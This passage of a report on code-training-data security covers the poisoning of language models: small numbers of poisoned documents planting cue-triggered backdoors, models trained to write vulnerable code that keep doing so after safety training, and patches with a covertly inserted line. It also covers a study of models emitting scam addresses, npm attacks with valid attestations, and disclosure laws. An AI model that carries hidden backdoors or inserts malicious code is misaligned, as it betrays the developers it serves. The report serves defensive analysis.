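*C* and *a* varied with the model's size and how long it had trained. If *a* were 1, adding enough clean text to cut the poisoned share to a tenth would also cut the damage to a tenth. Halder and colleagues used larger poisoned shares than the backdoor studies and didn't test hidden cues, so their result doesn't conflict with the finding about 250 documents.

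One plausible explanation is that clean data counteracts some kinds of poisoned data but not others. For the sample projects that teach an obsolete way to protect passwords, every project that uses a modern method is a counterexample, and a larger corpus contains more of them. But a secret cue appears almost nowhere in clean data, so a larger corpus adds hardly any counterexamples. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

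If the first explanation is right, a planted vulnerability such as the album page's missing permission check would usually have little effect on a model, because so many other pages include the check. A corpus builder would worry most about poison written specifically to respond to a cue.

The poison also has to get into the corpus, which Anthropic argues was already the main obstacle for attackers, more than the number of documents they needed. Graf and colleagues simulated inserting poisoned comments on websites to estimate how difficult this would be. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had comments. Converting those pages to plain text preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and the usual corpus filters kept 5.5% of what was left. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so someone who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider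 this feasible with automated tools.

Getting into a code corpus is probably easier, because an attacker can publish a repository, and the filters for The Stack v3 kept some content from most repositories. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) points out that an attacker who relies on pull requests to popular projects needs maintainers to merge them and a corpus builder to collect the result, which would probably keep the poisoned share very low. A low share is reassuring only if the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number.

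### Poisoned code models in experiments

Researchers have been poisoning code-suggestion models in experiments since 2021, and it has often worked. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Schuster and colleagues in which poisoned training files led models to suggest insecure code in situations the researchers had chosen. In 2024, Aghakhani and colleagues demonstrated a variant that could evade automated filters for suspicious code. Hubinger and colleagues reported the same year that models they had trained to write vulnerable code in certain situations still did so after safety training. The amount of poisoned code required can be small. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* mentions, without naming it, a 2025 experiment that needed about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000. Mada, who works for a security company, also fine-tuned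 five freely available models so that they added an unwanted line to every patch they wrote for one project, but to none for the other projects tested. An attacker who only publishes code would not control the fine-tuning as Mada did.

### Scam addresses in generated code

Chen and colleagues studied whether models that people already use would write code containing the addresses of scam websites. Running such code may send the user's money or passwords to a criminal. The study didn't involve poisoning a model.

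Researchers started with two lists of known scam sites and found 28,570 pages that they could still read. Language models turned the text of these pages into more than 265,000 requests for code or for software to use. Four models released in 2024 or 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3) wrote code in reply. The researchers ran every web address in that code through three scam detectors and counted an address as malicious if any detector flagged it. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address.

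The researchers then collected 1,377 requests for which all four models had produced one. Three people had checked that these were requests a developer might reasonably make. When the researchers tried them on seven other models from 2025, the results varied widely:

| Model | Requests answered with a malicious address | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% |
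| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best partly because it refused so many of the requests.

Chen and colleagues describe the second set of rates as a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in normal use. Even 4.24% is probably much higher than the normal rate, because every request came from the text of a scam page. The models are also at least a year old. When the researchers tested GPT-4o again in November 2025, about half of the 1,377 requests still produced a malicious address, compared with all of them two months earlier. They suggest OpenAI may have updated the model. The researchers had also chosen these requests because GPT-4o failed on them the first time, which could explain part of the drop.

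The study's weakest claim is that its results show that the training data was contaminated. Chen and colleagues didn't examine the models' training corpora, and some models may have copied an address from the request. Of the 3,150 requests for which all four original models produced a malicious address, 63% already named a scam site.

The better evidence comes from the 1,035 requests in the final set that didn't name one. The seven later models still gave malicious addresses in reply to 14% to 49% of these. The four original models also had 2,029 malicious domains (website names) in common across the whole experiment. The researchers attribute this overlap to scam sites that any large crawl of the web would collect.

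This is plausible, but the models might instead have guessed the addresses. Several models asked about an invented service called QuickTokenSwap might guess quicktokenswap.com, even if none of them had seen it before. If a scammer owned that address, the detectors would flag it. Searching for the malicious addresses in a public corpus such as The Stack v3 would help settle the question, at least for models trained on it. It would also show whether the addresses came from code repositories or only from ordinary web pages.

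AI companies can block an address without knowing where it came from. They could compare the addresses in generated code with lists of known scams before showing the code to the user. Chen and colleagues recommend this because the general safety filters they tried caught few of the malicious programs.

### Malware and the public record

Most of the malware researchers have counted on GitHub steals passwords and other credentials from developers. It has to run to do this, and training doesn't run the code in the corpus. The model only learns to predict the text.

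The number of known PolinRider infections isn't comparable to the 250 documents in the 2025 study, though it is about 30 times larger. Souly and colleagues wrote their documents to teach a model one response to one cue, while PolinRider was designed to infect computers. Most of the malware was in configuration files, where clean examples would greatly outnumber it. Suppose a corpus had 10 million such files (an invented figure) and 7,600 were infected. A model that reproduced this proportion would add the malware to about one in 1,300 of the configuration files it wrote. The real rate would probably be lower, because corpus filters remove some disguised code.

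Malware could still affect a model, because a model may memorise text that appears thousands of times and might repeat it if a developer asked it to complete an infected file. This would be a side effect of an attack on developers, and the attacker would gain little from it.

None of these studies establishes whether anyone has deliberately changed a production code model through public repositories, which is a harder question. Chen and colleagues describe a case from November 2024 that comes fairly close. A user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy a cryptocurrency token on a particular trading platform. The code it wrote sent the private key for the user's wallet to a scam website. The user ran it, and within 30 minutes someone had taken about $2,500.

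Security researchers found that the scammers had published documentation for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust. According to Chen and colleagues, the scammers wanted both people and AI systems to find the documentation. No maintainer of a legitimate project had a chance to refuse it, because the scammers published it themselves.

This case doesn't confirm that the scammers poisoned the model through repositories. Chen and colleagues don't show whether ChatGPT learned the address in training or found it through a web search, or which site it came from. Only OpenAI could check its training data for the address, and even if it was there, someone would have to show that it led to the answer. Because most companies keep their training data private, outsiders could rarely confirm a successful attack, so a lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence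 that none had happened.

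## What provenance records prove about code

Even if OpenAI found the scam site's address in its training data, it would have to know where the matching text came from before it could blame a GitHub repository. Provenance is a record of where a piece of code came from and how someone produced it. Developers and corpus builders keep several kinds of provenance record, but none shows that the code is harmless or that its author is honest.

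### What each record shows

A commit's signature shows which key somebody used to sign it. When Ben signs a commit to his spreadsheet library, his computer creates the signature with a private key that only he should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If it is valid, whoever signed the commit had Ben's private key, and nobody has changed the commit since.

A thief who has only a developer's access token can't sign with their key, but malware on the developer's laptop may be able to copy both. The signature also covers the commit's dates, but those can still be false. Anyone can create a key under an invented name, and Jia Tan's signature on the backdoored xz release archives was valid.

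A build attestation is a signed statement of which system built a file and from what source code. For example, it could show that GitHub's servers built the tidysheets package from Ben's repository. The attacker behind the lookalike tidysheet could get an attestation for their own repository but not for Ben's, so a user who checked the repository's name would see the difference.

An attestation is worth less if an outsider can interfere with the build. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard developed under OpenSSF, therefore has three levels for builds. Version 1.2 added four levels for source code:

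| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the package was built |
| Build 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record |
| Build 3 | The service also stops builds from affecting one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach |
| Source 1 | The code is in a version control system such as Git |
| Source 2 | The hosting service preserves the history of protected branches and records how they changed |
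| Source 3 | The hosting service enforces the project's own rules for changes |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change |

Source Level 4 is the most relevant to a training corpus, because it would identify code that a second person had approved. If enough projects published this evidence, a corpus builder could measure the share of code that gets reviewed, rather than guessing it from popular packages. Approval still wouldn't prove that anyone had read the code carefully, and an attacker who controlled two maintainers' accounts could approve their own change.

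A Software Heritage identifier, or SWHID, shows exactly which content someone is referring to. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public source code, calculates each identifier from the content itself, as Git does, so changing one character of a file changes its identifier. An identifier doesn't show that code is safe, because malware gets one in the same way as any other file.

A corpus entry shows where the crawler found a file. For each repository in The Stack v3, Hugging Face lists the name, GitHub's numeric ID and the commit it copied, along with an identifier for the text of each file it kept. None of the listed fields records whether anyone signed the commit or reviewed the code.

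### Malicious packages with valid attestations

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a project that makes tools for building websites. This took about six minutes, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). The malware, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, was a worm that spread by itself, using stolen credentials to infect packages from other publishers, including the AI company Mistral.

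Several reports, including one from StepSecurity, the company that discovered the attack, said the packages had valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, called the attack the "first documented npm worm that produces validly-attested malicious packages". This claim is narrower than saying that no malicious package of any kind had carried a valid attestation before.

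The claim about Level 3 was wrong. SLSA (2026) explained that the signatures were genuine but that npm's built-in attestations reach only Build Level 2. In this attack, TanStack's automated checks ran a stranger's code, which altered stored files that the release process later reused. The attacker's code then ran inside the release process, where it took a temporary credential and published the packages. A Level 3 build service would have blocked this route, because Level 3 requires the service to prevent one build from tampering with another's stored files.

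The attestations on the malicious packages accurately recorded that GitHub's servers had built them from TanStack's official repository, using its usual release process on the main branch. A check for the expected repository and builder would therefore have passed. Debian's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) adds that the attacker had not modified the release process. The attestations couldn't establish that the packages contained only TanStack's code, though a user could reasonably have concluded this from them.

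GitHub's records contained a better clue, because both runs of the release process that published malicious packages had ended in failure. Kurmi reports that in one of them TanStack's tests had failed, so the normal publishing step never ran. SLSA suggests that an alert for packages published during failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. An attacker with full control of the process could avoid triggering such an alert by letting the run finish normally.

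In a second case, on 28 August, an attacker published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that generates data-fetching code for web applications. This attack didn't depend on one build interfering with another. Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, found that the attacker didn't need a maintainer's npm password or a long-lived token, because the project let any GitHub user start its release process from a pull request. A stranger could therefore run their own code with permission to publish.

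Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported that all ten compromised versions had valid provenance. Their attestations correctly identified GitHub's build system and the project's own release process. In *Mini Shai-Hulud worm hits openapi-react-query-codegen*, Kennedy (2026) pointed out that valid provenance did not show the contents were safe. Build Level 3 might not have helped, because the maintainers had in effect given strangers permission to use the release process.

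The malicious code never reached the project's default branch. *Mini Shai-Hulud hits openapi-react-query-codegen* (2026), published by the security company Mend.io, found that branch and the GitHub releases unchanged by the attack. A crawler that copied only default branches would have collected clean code, but one that copied npm that evening might have collected malware. Sources disagree about when the malware was removed. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) puts the removal at about 23:11 UTC, roughly three hours after the first malicious version appeared, while Mend.io puts it at 04:11 the next morning, which would be about eight hours after.

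There were other cases. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) reports that 32 packages from the software company Red Hat had valid attestations when attackers released malicious versions in June. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes another malicious npm package with valid provenance in September.

In July an attacker took a different approach at AsyncAPI, which makes tools for describing how programs exchange messages. According to Chainguard's *AsyncAPI supply chain compromise* (2026), the attacker stole a service account's token and pushed malicious commits, which made the release process publish five backdoored versions with valid provenance. If any of those commits were on a default branch, a crawler could have collected them.

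Chainguard, which builds its own copies of open-source packages for customers, says its builds of the malicious versions failed a comparison with the original source code, so it never published them. SLSA also recommends independent rebuilding. If someone adds malicious code during a build, a clean rebuild from the same source should produce a different file. Rebuilding doesn't help if the malicious code is already in the source, which is where a crawler would find it.

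### How much code has these records

Some kinds of provenance record cover much more code than others. Every Git commit has an identifier, so a corpus builder can record one for every repository, but signatures and attestations exist only where developers have set them up or a service creates them automatically.

More than 1,500 npm packages use a related feature that lets a GitHub repository publish a package. That figure is a minimum, not an adoption rate, because it comes from Zorz's count of packages open to takeover, which leaves out those that use the feature safely. The attacks of 2026 can't be used to estimate a rate either, since they became notable because the packages had attestations.

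Even if most packages on npm or PyPI had build attestations, most of the code in a training corpus would not. A build attestation covers a package, and most of the 224 million repositories in The Stack v3 have probably never produced a package. Signed commits are more relevant to code on GitHub, but people who write malware can sign their own commits, so a corpus in which every commit was signed could still be full of malware.

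### Recalling code from a corpus

Provenance is most useful to a corpus builder after someone has discovered malicious code. With good records, the builder can find the affected files, remove them from future versions of the dataset and warn people who have already used them.

Suppose a thief uses Ben's token to push malicious code to tidysheets on 3 June. A crawler copies the default branch on 20 July. Ben discovers the attack on 1 September, removes the code and publishes the malicious commit's identifier.

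The corpus builder looks up tidysheets by its numeric ID, in case Ben has renamed it, and finds the commit that the crawler copied. Each Git commit includes the identifier of the commit before it, so the builder can follow the commits back to see what the copy contained. The builder doesn't have to rely on the dates in the commits, which the thief may have forged.

| What the builder finds | Decision |
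|---|---|
| The copied commit comes before the malicious one | Keep the copy |
| The copy's history includes the malicious commit but not Ben's fix | Remove the affected files |
| The copy's history includes both | Keep the copy if the fix was complete |
| The copied commit isn't in the repository's current history | Examine the files or look for an older copy of the history |

In this case the copy includes the malicious commit but not the fix. The builder looks up the affected files by their content and finds identical copies in, say, 12 other repositories. The builder can then remove all 13 copies from the next version of the dataset, including the 12 that Ben couldn't have removed.

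The builder can use a security company's report instead of Ben's, but that report may identify files differently from Hugging Face. Hugging Face uses each file's SHA-1 hash, a short code calculated from its text. SafeDep's report on the August attack lists SHA-256 hashes, which are calculated differently. Converting one to the other requires the file, so the builder would need a copy of the malware or would have to calculate SHA-256 hashes for the whole corpus.

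Finally, the builder checks which versions of the dataset included the files and who trained models on them. *From Software Heritage to CodeCommons* (Di Cosmo, 2026) lists several models that used The Stack. Apertus, a model from Swiss public research institutions, used version 1.2 and an educational selection from version 2. If the malicious code was in version 1.2, the builder would know to contact Apertus's developers, who could check whether their filters had removed it. Deleting the file wouldn't change a model already trained on it, but the developers could test the model for related behaviour and leave the file out next time.

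Recalling malicious code after a crawl makes late discoveries more useful. If maintainers review half of all malicious code and recognise half of what they review, they find a quarter of it. If they make only a fifth of those discoveries before the crawl, they keep 5% of all malicious code out of the snapshot. A perfect recall would remove the other 20% they found, keeping a total of 25% out of later training. It could also remove malware that outsiders found in projects with no reviewers.

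### Where a recall can fail

The lookup becomes much harder when someone has rewritten the repository's history. If Ben force-pushes an old, clean version over the malicious commit, the commit the crawler copied may no longer be on any branch. Its absence alone doesn't prove the copy was malicious. GitHub's push records could help show the order of events, and Software Heritage might have saved the repository before Ben cleaned it up.

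Attackers rewrite Git history too. Mend.io reports that the August attacker force-pushed both pull-request branches to remove the malicious commits, but investigators could still reach the originals through references that GitHub keeps for pull requests.

A commit can also appear to belong to a project that never accepted it, because GitHub stores commits from forks alongside those from the original repository. Kurmi found that a link containing the name of TanStack's repository led to a malicious commit that existed only in the attacker's fork. Anyone investigating a commit should therefore check whether it was ever on one of the project's own branches. This problem mostly doesn't affect entries in The Stack v3 because the crawler took each commit from the default branch.

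Looking up exact content misses files that differ even slightly. SafeDep found that eight of the August versions contained a large malicious file that differed in each version, so searching for one file's identifier would have found only that version. A smaller malicious file was identical in all eight, so searching for it would have found every version, but a builder can't count on attackers to reuse a file.

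The near-duplicate labels in The Stack v3 can identify altered copies but don't show which ones are safe. If a copy of the photo-sharing project's album page is missing a permission check, it will probably have the same label as the correct version. Removing every file with that label would delete the good versions too. Somebody has to look at the differences or write a test for the missing check.

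PolinRider would be a good test of how well recall works, because The Hacker News reports evidence that the campaign began before the crawl for The Stack v3 ended. A researcher could look up the known infected repositories and also search the corpus for text that the malware leaves behind. The text search would be particularly useful where the attackers had rewritten a repository's history. Nobody seems to have published such a check, so it isn't known whether the corpus contains any PolinRider malware.

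A company that keeps its training data secret can still recall malicious code internally if it recorded where each file came from. But outsiders can't tell whether it found the code or did anything about it. Di Cosmo argues that when companies don't disclose their data, developers can't find out whether their code was used and have no way to get it removed. A maintainer trying to withdraw malicious code would have the same problem.

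### CodeCommons

Di Cosmo, who directs Software Heritage, proposes that AI developers publish the SWHIDs of their training files. Anyone with a malicious file could then calculate its SWHID and check whether it was on the list, without the developer releasing the code itself. SWHIDs are an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670. The Software Heritage archive holds more than 50 billion items from over 5,000 code-hosting platforms.

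Such a list would be fairly small. The part of a SWHID that identifies the content takes up 20 bytes, so a list for the 15.6 billion files whose text is in The Stack v3 would need at most about 312 gigabytes, roughly 0.3% of the 110 terabytes of code. But the list would have the same weakness as any exact lookup, and outsiders would have to trust the company not to leave files out.

Software Heritage is developing a broader system called CodeCommons, with 5 million euros of French funding over 32 months. It is meant to connect archived code with its licence, dependencies and related discussions, and to help people trace where generated code came from. AI developers could use the same collection instead of each crawling the code themselves.

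By May 2026, CodeCommons had produced its first prototypes for finding code with a similar meaning. These could eventually help a corpus builder find altered copies that an exact identifier would miss, but they haven't yet been shown to support a recall across a full training corpus. Di Cosmo also described a proposal for automatically respecting developers' wishes about AI training. Tracing a model's output back to its sources was still difficult, partly because the archive contains so many connections between files, commits and projects.

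## What laws and standards require about the origin of training code

Ben may want to know which AI companies trained on tidysheets while the thief's code was in it. If a company used The Stack v3, he can look up his repository in the dataset's public records. If the company's training data is private, he can learn only what the company must publish by law or chooses to tell him.

The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require AI developers to describe their training data. The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires companies that sell software to keep a record of its components. Government agencies have also published voluntary guidance, and software groups have proposed formats for an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a model.

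For each law or standard, the last column of this table shows whether an outsider such as Ben could learn if a particular compromised repository was in a company's training data, assuming the company complied in full.

| Instrument | Who it applies to | Status in December 2026 | Could Ben find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, public summary | Companies offering general-purpose AI models in the EU | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | In part |
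| EU code of practice | AI companies that sign it | Voluntary | No |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | In force since January 2026, but xAI is challenging it in court | In part |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and devices, and some open-source organisations | Partly in force, with most duties starting in December 2027 | No |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Developers of generative AI | Voluntary | No |
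| Joint guidance on AI data security | Organisations that build or use AI | Voluntary | No |
| AI bills of materials | Developers who adopt them | Voluntary formats | In part, if the developer publishes a detailed one |

### The EU's summary of training content

Any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, even an open-source one, must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary, which covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning.

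How much Ben could learn from the form depends on where the company got its code. If the company used public datasets, it must name the large ones and link to them where possible. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind (such as text) that the company used, measured after filtering.

Suppose a company trains on 20 trillion tokens of public text, which puts the threshold for naming a dataset at 600 billion tokens. If it uses all 4.9 trillion tokens of The Stack v3, it has to name the dataset, and Ben can look up tidysheets in it. If it uses only the 500 billion tokens it considers best, it can describe the dataset in general terms without naming it. Even if the company names the dataset, Ben can't tell whether its filters kept his files, because the company only has to explain its general approach to selecting files.

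Ben would learn less from a company that crawled GitHub itself. The company has to list the internet domains that supplied the most content, normally the top 10%, though small companies can list fewer. GitHub would almost certainly be on the list, but all its repositories would appear under one entry, github.com. The Commission also encourages companies to tell copyright holders, on request, whether they used content from a domain that isn't listed, but this wouldn't help Ben because he would already know that the company used GitHub.

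The Commission states that the form "does not require disclosure of the details for the specific data and works". A complaint might not get Ben an answer either, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, will not check "whether specific content has been used or not".

The form can sometimes help Ben rule a company out, because it gives the months when the company's crawlers collected data. If the crawlers stopped in May, they can't have copied code the thief pushed on 3 June, although the company could still have got it from someone else's dataset.

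Companies must also describe how they remove illegal content. The Commission's examples are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. Malware isn't among them, so a company could probably complete this part without revealing whether it scans its code.

The EU AI Act's duty to publish training summaries has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish them for models already on the market. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed some rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, but enforcement of the summary requirement went ahead.

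Companies can also sign a code of practice, which WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* calls a "voluntary compliance mechanism". Signatories keep a description of how they obtained and selected their data and looked for unsuitable sources. They give it to the AI Office on request but don't have to publish it.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Officials may therefore learn more about a company's methods than Ben does, but the code of practice doesn't require a list of repositories.

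### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system and makes it available to Californians, even free of charge. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, and developers have had to publish their documentation since 1 January 2026. Small developers aren't exempt. The law does exempt systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

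AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the current text of the law, which lists 12 topics that developers must document. The most relevant topic here is "the sources or owners of the datasets". Developers must also state when they collected the data and whether they cleaned it.

All of this is part of a "high-level summary", and Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law doesn't define "high-level". An earlier draft required a "description of each dataset". According to the law firm ECJ, legislators dropped that wording after recognising that a developer's choice of datasets might be a trade secret. ECJ still doubts that a single summary of all the datasets would satisfy the law.

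A developer could comply by naming The Stack v3, which would give Ben a dataset to check. The largest companies have been much vaguer. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure as grouping its data into broad sources, such as public material, partner data, user information and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018, so Ben couldn't use that date to rule anything out. The disclosure from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also names only broad groups.

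The law sets no penalties of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. Nobody yet knows how much detail a court would require.

xAI sued in December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing the law. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it while the case continued. MLex (2026) quotes his finding that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim, but not that it was likely to win. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. Until it rules otherwise, developers still have to comply.

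### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with code as part of a product. Manufacturers, which include companies that sell software, must draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. If a budgeting app uses tidysheets directly, the app's list must include it. If the app uses tidysheets only through another library, tidysheets may not be listed, because the list only has to cover "the top-level dependencies".

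A company that sells an AI coding assistant would need such a list for the software in the product, but probably not for the code its model learned from. Ben couldn't insist on seeing the list in any case, because according to the Act's introductory notes, manufacturers "should not be obliged to make the SBOM public."

Manufacturers must also take reasonable care when they use other people's components, including those from unpaid developers. The checks suggested in the Act include whether a component has known vulnerabilities and whether it gets regular security updates. These checks could expose a neglected package, but they would be less useful against a patient attacker. In February 2024, for example, xz had an active maintainer, and nobody had yet reported the backdoor.

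Some of the Act's duties could help corpus builders indirectly. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has written. Manufacturers must also publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed in their own products. More public reports would allow more complete searches for vulnerable files, like the one Jahanshahi and Mockus ran on The Stack v2.

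The Act imposes few duties on the people who write open-source code. It doesn't apply to those who contribute to projects they aren't responsible for, which exempts Ana. Ben is responsible for tidysheets, but he gives it away, and the Act doesn't treat open-source software as commercial if its developers make no money from it. He can accept donations as long as he isn't trying to make a profit. If he charged companies more for support than it costs him to provide, he might count as a manufacturer.

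Under the Cyber Resilience Act, organisations that give open-source projects long-term support can be "stewards". Rybczynska (2025) says in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* that no earlier law had defined this category. It includes foundations, non-profits and companies that support a project without selling it. An individual like Ben can't be a steward, because the category covers only legal persons.

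The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to have a documented cybersecurity policy and to cooperate with the authorities. Stewards must also report serious incidents that affect the systems they provide to developers and, if they are involved in developing the software, vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They can't be fined for breaking these rules.

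Under the Act, hosting code doesn't by itself make GitHub or PyPI responsible for it as a seller. A host may count as a steward, but stewards don't have to check what strangers upload. The Act therefore wouldn't require PyPI to scan the lookalike package tidysheet before publishing it.

Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents since 11 September 2026. Most of the Act, including the article on stewards, applies from 11 December 2027.

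### Voluntary guidance and AI bills of materials

NIST, the US standards agency, published SP 800-218A in July 2024 as secure-development guidance for generative AI. It recommends that developers check training data for signs of poisoning or tampering and record its origin when they know it. This should be easier for code than for most web text, because a crawler can record the repository and commit. But a crawler may find a file in a repository other than the one where it originated, as happened with many files in The Stack v2.

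In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and other security agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. They recommend keeping a signed record of where data came from and how it has changed, and using hashes to check that nobody has altered it. A hash would reveal tampering with the builder's copy of tidysheets after the crawl, but not the thief's code, which was already there when the crawler arrived.

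A company that followed both sets of guidance would be well prepared to search its corpus when Ben reported the attack. It wouldn't have to tell him the result, since neither document requires companies to publish their records.

An AI bill of materials could contain the answer Ben needs. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for listing software components, can now describe models and datasets. A developer could use them to name The Stack v3, or to list individual files with their hashes. The developer chooses the level of detail, and a list that said only "public code" would help Ben no more than OpenAI's summary does.

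The Cyber Resilience Act lets the European Commission specify what a software bill of materials contains. Even if the Commission could use this power to require a list of training datasets, manufacturers wouldn't have to publish it.

### Whether companies should disclose individual files

Di Cosmo makes the most direct case for file-level disclosure, proposing that AI developers publish an identifier for every training file. Ben could then look for the thief's files himself, even if the company ignored his emails. He could also check whether the company had removed those files from the training data for its next model.

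Others support disclosure because it would make AI companies more accountable. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes a court brief from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and several researchers. They argue that problems in secret training data, such as personal information and illegal material, "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone".

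The quoted list doesn't mention malicious code, but the argument also applies to it, because ordinary tests didn't expose the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports California. A statement in its *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that the companies building AI systems shouldn't decide what the public knows about them. But the institute and the researchers were defending a law that requires summaries, so they may not support requiring a list of every file.

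xAI objects even to summaries. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argues that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it trains its models. It spends heavily on finding good data that its rivals don't use, and it doubts that consumers care about technical details. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

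This argument seems weak for public code, which any competitor can copy, but it is stronger against disclosing a complete list of files. A competitor could compare the list with The Stack v3 and see which files the company had discarded, which might reveal a lot about its filters. The Commission designed its form to keep this kind of information confidential.

According to Popular AI, California replies that the law asks only for broad descriptions and that xAI has yet to name a specific trade secret that complying would expose. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal also thought xAI had relied too much on "generalizations and hypotheticals". California's reply may be a good defence of the law, but it depends on the summaries being too general to answer Ben's question, so a state that required lists of files would need a different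 defence.

Disclosure also exposes companies to lawsuits. This is partly intentional, since the Commission wants the EU summaries to help copyright holders enforce their rights. A company that listed every file might reveal that it had accidentally broken the licences of some of them. Jahanshahi and Mockus could find such files in The Stack v2 because its builders had published what was in it. A company that keeps its data private faces less risk from such a search.

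Small developers may find detailed disclosure especially hard. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised this objection to another California bill, AB 412, which would have required developers to track copyrighted works in their training data. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, Mullin (2025) welcomed the delay and called the bill a threat to small developers. A company that already stores an identifier for each file could publish a list fairly easily, but one that discarded its records would have to reconstruct them.

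Attackers could also use a file list to learn which repositories a company had copied and might copy again, and whether it had collected files they had poisoned. The list would reveal little about a broad crawl of GitHub, because attackers can already assume that the crawler will visit most public repositories. The risk is greater for a small, carefully chosen collection. If a company took its programming exercises from 200 projects, attackers could learn from a public list which 200 groups of maintainers to target.

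A company could avoid many of these problems by answering questions about specific files without publishing the whole list. Ben would submit the identifiers of the malicious files, and the company would say whether it had trained on them, removed them or never collected them. To stop competitors from reconstructing the list through millions of queries, it could answer only about files that a maintainer or security company had reported as malicious. Ben would have to trust the reply, though an auditor could check a sample.

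None of the three laws requires such a service, and the Ninth Circuit's decision may affect whether US states can require one. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undermine transparency laws across the country. A company could offer the service voluntarily, but the service would depend on someone finding the malicious code and reporting exactly which files it affected.

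## What maintainers could take on, and at what cost

Ben could report the thief's code only because he noticed it, and many maintainers have little time to look for such code. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business customers, 78% of unpaid hobbyists spent ten hours a week or less on their projects. Among people who earned most or all of their income from this work, 82% spent more than 20 hours a week.

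Few maintainers make a living from open source. Lippert's *Many open source maintainers quit* cites Tidelift figures showing that about 60% of maintainers earn nothing and about 12% earn a living from the work. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source software, gives a different breakdown in *what open source maintainers shared with us*. It found that 33% were unpaid but wanted pay, and around 30% earned something but not enough to live on. It ran the survey while planning a fellowship for maintainers, so people who wanted money may have been more likely to answer.

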